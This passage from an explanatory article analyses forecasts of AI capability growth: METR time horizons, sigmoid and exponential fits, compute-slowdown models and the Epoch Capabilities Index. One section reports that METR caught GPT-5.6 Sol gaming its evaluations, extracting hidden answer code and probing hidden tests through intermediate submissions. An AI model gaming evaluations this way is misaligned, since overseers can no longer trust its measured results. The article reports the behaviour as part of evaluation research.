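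Short windows also make the slope less certain, as they do for technology costs. A forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing the chart may also overestimate the slope, because a recent run of good results makes a short window more attractive.

Even the fastest rate in the table may be out of date. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

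This would be a structural break with a known mechanism, which is more convincing than a change in a trend line alone. But it concerns one company and a different index, and METR warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

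### A hindcast from February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February 2025 with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to the long-run rate, the forecast time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or about 3.2 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, the forecast is about 14.8 hours. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

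The 89-day rate looks much better, but nobody could have used it in February 2025 because METR fitted it to systems released up to November 2025. The fit therefore included data from most of the year being forecast. Forecasters did have a different fast rate at the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original study suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

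| Doubling time | Known by March 2025? | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Roughly, as the long-run rate | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Four months | Yes, as a possible acceleration | 4.7 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 89 days | No | 8.4 hours | 14.8 hours |
| Measured value | | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |

The long-run rate was clearly too slow, since both of its forecasts fall below the 95% intervals of the measurements. Which of the other two rates was more accurate depends on when the test ends. In November the four-month rate was closer, being only slightly low while the 89-day rate was far too high. Three months later the 89-day rate was closer, because of one exceptional system at the end of the series.

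Uncertainty in the measurements leaves just as wide a range of doubling times. Growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days means a doubling about every 97 days. Replacing 12 hours with the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives 144 days, and the upper end gives 57. METR has also published a small part of its task suite, including five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Without the published tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the doubling time becomes about four months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those five. The 60-minute value also predates METR's correction, while the 12-hour value follows it, so the two are not fully comparable.

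On 14 January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Mythos Preview's estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours passed her 20th percentile, but the task suite used for that estimate can't reliably measure whether any system has passed her median.

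Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have improved its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

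### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's log scale, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two increases are equal achievements. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and let the data determine the shape of this relationship, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average.

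The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of a few minutes, so systems needed much less improvement for the first tenfold increase in task length than for the second.

To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test. They kept each family together so that the fitting data would not include near-copies of test tasks. Their two models did better on all 12 measures of prediction error than a version of METR's model in which every AI system has the same β.

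Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same curve. The test held out tasks rather than later years, so it measures how well each model describes existing systems, not how well it would forecast new ones.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability from its results without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's time horizons. METR's line may therefore track growing ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

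The flat stretch matters more for forecasts beyond the longest tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement could multiply the time horizon by ten. If difficulty rises steeply there, the time horizon could stall even while systems kept improving at the old rate. Results on shorter tasks cannot show which will happen.

### The top of the task suite

To place an upper limit on a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails. The 2026 suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours and none longer than 30. Claude Opus 4.6's interval reaches 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks available (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16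 hours were unreliable.

METR is also least certain about the length of the long tasks. People had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the rest, METR used estimates, and it found that about a fifth of such estimates differ from the true length by more than a factor of four. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long. METR calculated that correcting for this could lower the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though it considered the size of the effect very uncertain.

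A bigger problem emerged in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of how long a task the model can complete depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

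| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

If the record had doubled every 89 days, it would have grown from 12 hours in early February to about 36 hours by late June. The lowest value would suggest that progress had stopped, and the highest that the doubling time had fallen to about a month. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a system does the work as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the lowest value may understate its ability.

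METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other systems, based partly on other benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for a safety assessment, but it means this system cannot serve as an independent test of the trend.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the suite is exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since a time horizon of about an hour at that rate lies well inside the range of the tasks. METR reports that the 50% and 80% figures have followed very similar trends, so the 80% figure could extend the record for a while. However, it is more sensitive to the choice of curve. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives raise it by up to 100%, while they lower the 50%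 figure by at most 35%. A 95% figure would depend even more on the curve and on rare failures in short tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

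### Beyond well-specified software tasks

A two-hour task in METR's suite takes about two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelance programmer. An employee who already knows the code might do it faster. The tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR itself lists these as differences from ordinary work, in a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, and adds that its tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

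Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He also considers the people whose times set the human baseline a small and biased sample. That objection affects the level of the time horizons more than their trend. If the testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the time horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged.

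The same reasoning applies to messy work if the gap between real projects and METR's suite stays constant. If AI systems could complete tasks only a tenth as long in real projects as in the suite, they would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later. That is about 10 months at the 89-day rate and 21 months at the 196-day rate. If the gap widened, task length would grow more slowly in real projects than in the suite, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct for this.

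METR looked for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found roughly exponential growth, but the time horizons were at very different levels, and some of the data were less reliable than its own. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The length at which AI success crosses 50% is informative only if longer tasks are reliably harder for AI, which may not be true in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it in understanding videos, and that another team found the same across a broad range of work tasks.

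The November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason for the gap, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. These are only two kinds of task, but both resemble parts of research that automatic scoring leaves out.

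Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* directly compares extrapolations of METR's series with internal data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of task AI can complete there. It also reports that, at 80% success, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR's own caveats would lead us to expect the difference in level. The difference in growth matters more for forecasting, because it would mean that the doubling time does not apply to this work either. But the growth data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

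## The 2026 claim that AI progress had begun to level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data on the length of task AI can complete fit a curve that was already flattening. Extrapolations of METR's series assume instead that this length will keep multiplying at a steady rate. The University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 systems, each the best available at its release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

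Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential improvement plausible. But they also wrote in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, and they gave the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Showing that exponential growth has ended requires much stronger evidence than showing that it is uncertain.

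### A model with two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also built a model that separates two sources of progress:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r is the added ability from training it to reason step by step. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and r counts only for reasoning models. If b and r are both sigmoids, the best fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

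Ge and colleagues explain this as one technology taking over from another. Base models improved quickly until further scaling became too expensive. OpenAI then released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and gains in reasoning kept the total growing. New technologies often improve fastest just after they are introduced, so they expected gains in reasoning to slow down as well.

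Because the parts multiply, their growth rates add. If five technologies follow identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, all five grow at first. After the first levels off, the total grows at about four-fifths of its original rate, then at three-fifths, and so on until growth stops. Kurzweil also describes long-run growth as a series of S-curves, but he assumes that a new one always starts in time. The fitted model contains only two S-curves, so it has to level off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and they leave that question to others.

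### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

The evidence for the simple sigmoid is its closer fit to the data. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential curve. The paper gives no unit, but these must be squared minutes, because all the time horizons in the data were under three hours. The typical errors were therefore about 5, 14 and 18 minutes, respectively.

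This comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, which minimises proportional errors instead. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested all the curves only on the data used to fit them.

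Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest systems almost all the influence. The table compares a large relative error for the oldest system with a small one for a recent system.

| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 4 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 2 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Predicting 151 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 | 196 | 0.009 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the 10% error for GPT-5 counts more than 100,000 times as much as the twofold error for GPT-2, whereas in logarithms the GPT-2 error counts about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error. A fit in minutes therefore nearly ignores the first years of the record and in effect matches a three-parameter curve to the five systems released in 2025. The total squared error of METR's curve is 15 × 340 = 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes could produce.

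Fitting a line to the logarithms has the opposite weakness, because a result from 2019 affects the slope as much as one from 2025, even if the process has changed in between. But logarithms suit the question better, because exponential growth means growing by the same ratio in each equal period.

Whether a sigmoid has an inflection point depends on the scale. On a log scale, it bends downward from the start, so there is no date when it changes from steepening to flattening. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore applies only when time horizons are plotted in minutes or hours on a linear scale.

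### The plateau and the next models

Ge and colleagues drew the plateau but did not state its height. We can estimate it because a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI released o3, with a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, shortly before that date, and GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, two months after it. If the curve passed close to both, its ceiling was between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

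These figures come from METR's original task suite, which METR replaced on 29 January 2026, eleven days before the date on the paper. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5 has a longer time horizon on the new suite, so the highest plausible ceiling rises too.

| | Original suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Highest plausible ceiling, twice GPT-5 | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
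| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | | At least 16 hours |

The paper did not include a result for Opus 4.5 that METR had published in December 2025. That result was slightly above the estimated ceiling on the original suite and below it on the new one, and METR's 95% interval on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. This one result could neither confirm nor refute a plateau.

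METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. Its time horizon of 12 hours was well above the ceiling, but the 95% interval extended down to 5.3 hours, and the estimate fell to about 7.2 hours without the tasks METR had made public. Mythos Preview provides much stronger evidence against the ceiling. Its time horizon was more than twice the highest plausible ceiling, so the plateau that the simple sigmoid predicted did not happen.

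The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off, so the results from early 2026 do not count against it. By July, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best systems reliably. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, which makes a general plateau since July unlikely.

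Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to the exponential trend. According to Naam, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. But the evidence does not show that progress on such work has stopped. OpenAI's data show slower growth from a lower level rather than a plateau.

### Why early data hide a ceiling

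The growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − h/L), where k is the initial rate, h the current value and L the ceiling. The rate is only 1% lower than at the start when the quantity reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% lower at 10% of the ceiling, when the quantity can still grow tenfold. The table shows a sigmoid with an initial doubling time of four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate relative to the start | Doubling time at that rate | Months since reaching 1% |
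|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4.0 months | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months | 14 |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 27 |
| 90% | 10% | 40 months | 39 |

When the trend has reached 10% of its ceiling, the inflection point is only about 13 months away, but to detect the slowdown a forecaster would have to distinguish a doubling time of 4.4 months from one of 4. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from about 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is too wide to tell the two apart.

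The ceiling is similarly hard to detect from the level of the curve. At 10% of the ceiling, a sigmoid is 10% below the exponential it started on, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below. METR says the error in its time horizons has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the gap between the curves reaches the size of a typical measurement error only at the inflection point. Averaging over many systems makes a smaller gap visible, but only if the early growth rate was constant, and METR's estimates suggest it was not.

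*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis of METR's results, compares four curves for the growth of AI ability that fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. One gives exponential growth in the time horizon, two can give faster growth, and the fourth levels off. On average, the exponential curve reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in September 2028 and the fastest-growing curve reaches them in November 2027, but the curve that levels off almost never does. The real uncertainty is larger because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

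This result supports the stated aim of Ge and colleagues but undermines their date for the inflection point. Their fit also places the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level, which is the bias Sandberg and colleagues warned of.

Ge and colleagues called for better ways to evaluate such forecasts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used hindcasts to compare eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On METR's time horizons and two of three other measures, the evidence favoured acceleration over a single steady trend. The best curve on these measures used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

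Epoch AI therefore agrees that reasoning models changed the trend, but finds that they sped up progress. Its analysis does not show when the gains would run out. None of its eight curves levels off, so the test does not compare acceleration directly with a sigmoid. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

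### Other forecasts that turned too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander accepts the common objection that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but points out that this does not tell us when the change will come. His list of turning points that were predicted too early begins with the forecast by Ge and colleagues.

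The International Energy Agency's solar power forecasts in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* rank second. Successive editions predicted that annual additions of solar capacity would level off or even fall, but they kept growing. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow soon, but birth rates kept falling at about the same pace. South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, but by then the forecasts had been wrong for years.

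Alexander also includes a trend that did level off, the aircraft speed record, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Faster aircraft would have needed another kind of engine, and no country had enough reason to pay for it. An engineer who knew the engines' limits and an economist who knew the demand could together have predicted this plateau, which the curve of past records did not show in advance.

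These examples show that forecasters can repeatedly predict a turn too early, but not how often they do. Alexander selected them because they failed, which creates the same problem as judging Kurzweil's law only by technologies that grew. A fair count would also include correct forecasts of a turn. Anyone who predicted in 1960 that world population growth would soon slow would have been right, because the demographic transition was about to lower birth rates in much of the world.

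### A default rule for a trend nobody understands

When a trend's causes are unknown, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, so if it has lasted T years and will last D years in total, the fraction already over, T/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

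The trend lasts at least another t years if D is at least T + t, which means that the fraction already over is at most T/(T + t). The probability of this is

P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age of the trend. Alexander calls this the average, but the mean of this distribution is infinite. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it would last at least two more years was 7/9, or 78%, leaving a 22% chance that it would end sooner.

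The answer depends on when the trend began.

| Trend counted from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander says the count should start from the last time the trend changed. If reasoning models changed the trend, as Epoch AI's results suggest, his rule gives a better than even chance that the faster rate will end within two years. Growth could then continue at the older, slower rate, so the two probabilities concern different events. A forecaster has to say whether the trend that might end is the latest growth rate or growth in general.

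The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to write about a trend when it has just done something striking or seems about to break. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues were describing population growth that had lasted about 2,000 years, and the rule would have given it a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years. The growth rate peaked eight years later. One unlikely event does not refute a rule about probabilities, but Alexander has not checked the rule's predictions against a large set of trends, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs.

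When we know the causes, that knowledge should override the rule, and Alexander agrees. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it doesn't need to consider how long the outbreak has lasted. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to explain what will cause it or accept the default.

### Slower growth in computing power

One possible cause is that AI companies will not be able to keep increasing their computing power as fast as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a forecast in November 2025, three months before Ge and colleagues published theirs. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

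Y = F(AC)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much more progress comes from extra experiments and β how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when compute growth slows.

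Both the time horizon and total compute grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. In the model, this implies that F is a power law and that

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's past systems. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year while time horizons doubled every seven months. If compute then only doubled each year, its growth rate on a log scale would be half as high, and time horizons would double every 14 months.

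Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% success seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress happens after compute growth slows. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes one year late, and one due in 2032 comes four years late.

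The forecast depends on several assumptions:

- OpenAI's spending follows its projections, grows after 2030 at the same rate as between 2029 and 2030, and keeps buying more compute per dollar at the past rate of improvement.
- Training and experiments keep about the same shares of total compute.
- The power law between compute and time horizon continues to hold.
- Compute limits algorithmic progress, and more research labour, whether human or AI, cannot replace it.

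Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But they estimated most of these time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top. If this flattening is real, slower compute growth causes longer delays. With the flattening included, the projected delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

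The length of the delay also depends on how fast time horizons double before the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly seven doublings short of a working month. If horizons double every seven months, they would reach a working month by spring 2030, well after the projected slowdown begins. If they double every four months, they would reach it by mid-2028, and slower compute growth would cause little delay.

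Faster progress may even undermine the model, which treats compute as the main limit. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

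If METR is right, AI labour can speed up progress even when compute growth does not accelerate, contrary to the model's fourth assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues briefly tried adding human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but they did not include AI systems that do research. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, which would make progress more vulnerable to a cut in spending.

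*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, forecasts a slowdown from a different cause. It estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly from a small base but cannot keep growing faster than total compute for long, so the analysis predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Ge and colleagues also expect the gains from reasoning to run out, but their model then predicts a plateau, whereas this analysis predicts slower exponential growth that would still multiply time horizons by about 27 in three years.

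## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the comparability of benchmarks

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and within months the suite was too easy for the best AI systems. Most benchmarks eventually reach this point, called saturation, because no score can rise above 100%. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

A benchmark distorts the trend even before it saturates. Suppose ability rises by the same amount every year and scores follow a logistic curve. The yearly scores might then be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, even though ability grew steadily. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive, but only within a narrow range of ability. A mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions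 at each level, so the results are noisier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the work.

### Linking benchmarks through the models they share

The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

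score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

For example, suppose model P has a score only on an easy benchmark, model R only on a hard one, and model Q on both. We set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0 and assume α is 1 for both benchmarks.

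| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested (2% predicted) | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | Not tested (99% predicted) | 73% | 5 |

Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it 2 units below. The hard benchmark therefore has a difficulty of 4. R is 1 unit above that, so its capability is 5. We can now compare P with R, even though they share no benchmark.

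But the comparison depends entirely on Q. If leaked questions had raised Q's score on the easy benchmark from 80% to 88%, the estimates for Q, R and the hard benchmark would all be 0.6 units too high. The assumption about α matters even more. If α were 0.5 for the hard benchmark, R's estimated capability would be 8 instead of 5. Estimating α for the hard benchmark would require scores from at least one more model on both benchmarks.

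Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with fewer than four results and estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

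### A forecast for October 2028

GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale. Extending the trend of 0.55 units a year from late 2025 gave Ho and colleagues a forecast of about 4.4 for October 2028. Since few readers know what a score of 4.4 means, they also estimated a conversion to METR's time horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models with both measurements and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

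The paper forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Elsewhere it rounds the forecast capability to 4.5, which the formula converts to about 2,800 hours. That is 17 weeks of work around the clock, or about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. Small differences on the index become very large differences in task length. A capability of 4.4 gives only about 1,900 hours. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to 3.8, or about 210 hours.

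Ho and colleagues also ran a hindcast using only models released before September 2024, a cutoff they chose as the worst case because the first reasoning models appeared just afterward. The hindcast slightly underestimated progress over the following year, in which every new record came from a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but one hindcast cannot show how often such forecasts succeed or how large their errors become after three years.

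### Faster growth after April 2024

The best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it.

Ho and colleagues found almost the same change by fitting two straight lines and estimating from the data where they meet. They also tested this method on simulated data without acceleration. It wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period. The bend alone is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI's later hindcasts, which favoured curves with acceleration, are stronger evidence.

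The bend also comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but they could still be the cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores as well as faster growth afterwards. When a trend is fitted with two lines that have to meet, the best fit to a jump may place the bend before it. The September 2026 edition of the index separates the two groups, and Epoch AI reports growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

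METR's time horizons also grew about 40% faster from October 2024. This only partly confirms the acceleration, because both measures rely heavily on programming tasks that a computer can mark.

### Testing the trend on the models of 2026

The rate of 15 points a year came from data up to December 2025, so models released since then can be used to test it out of sample. The table starts with GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025 and which scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. The later scores come from the same edition, except GPT-6 Astra's, which Epoch AI published separately that month.

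| Record-setting model | Release in 2026 | Forecast at 8 points a year | Forecast at 15 points a year | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.3 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 156.9 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 158.0 | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 159.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 160.9 | 166.0 | 167 |

On the dates in the table, the forecast using the faster rate was never off by more than 1.2 points, or about a month of progress. By September, the forecast using the older rate was six points too low. The faster rate did well for a trend forecast, but the comparison covers less than nine months. The table also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it includes only days when a new model set a record. On 31 August, the forecast was 165.9, but the record was still 162.5.

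The starting value also depends on the edition, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again. In the edition with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 154.0. Starting from that value on 11 December lowers the forecast for GPT-6 Astra to 164.9.

Recent models' scores usually change by about a point or less between these two editions, which hardly affects the long-run trend but can reverse a close ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one. Older models' scores can change more. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, gained 4.5 points.

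Anthropic built its own version of the index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores cannot be compared with those on the public version because too few results connect the internal and public data, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute. Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's version to assess the company's progress, so METR's finding that the pace had doubled cannot be checked directly against the public index.

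### What a straight line on the index means

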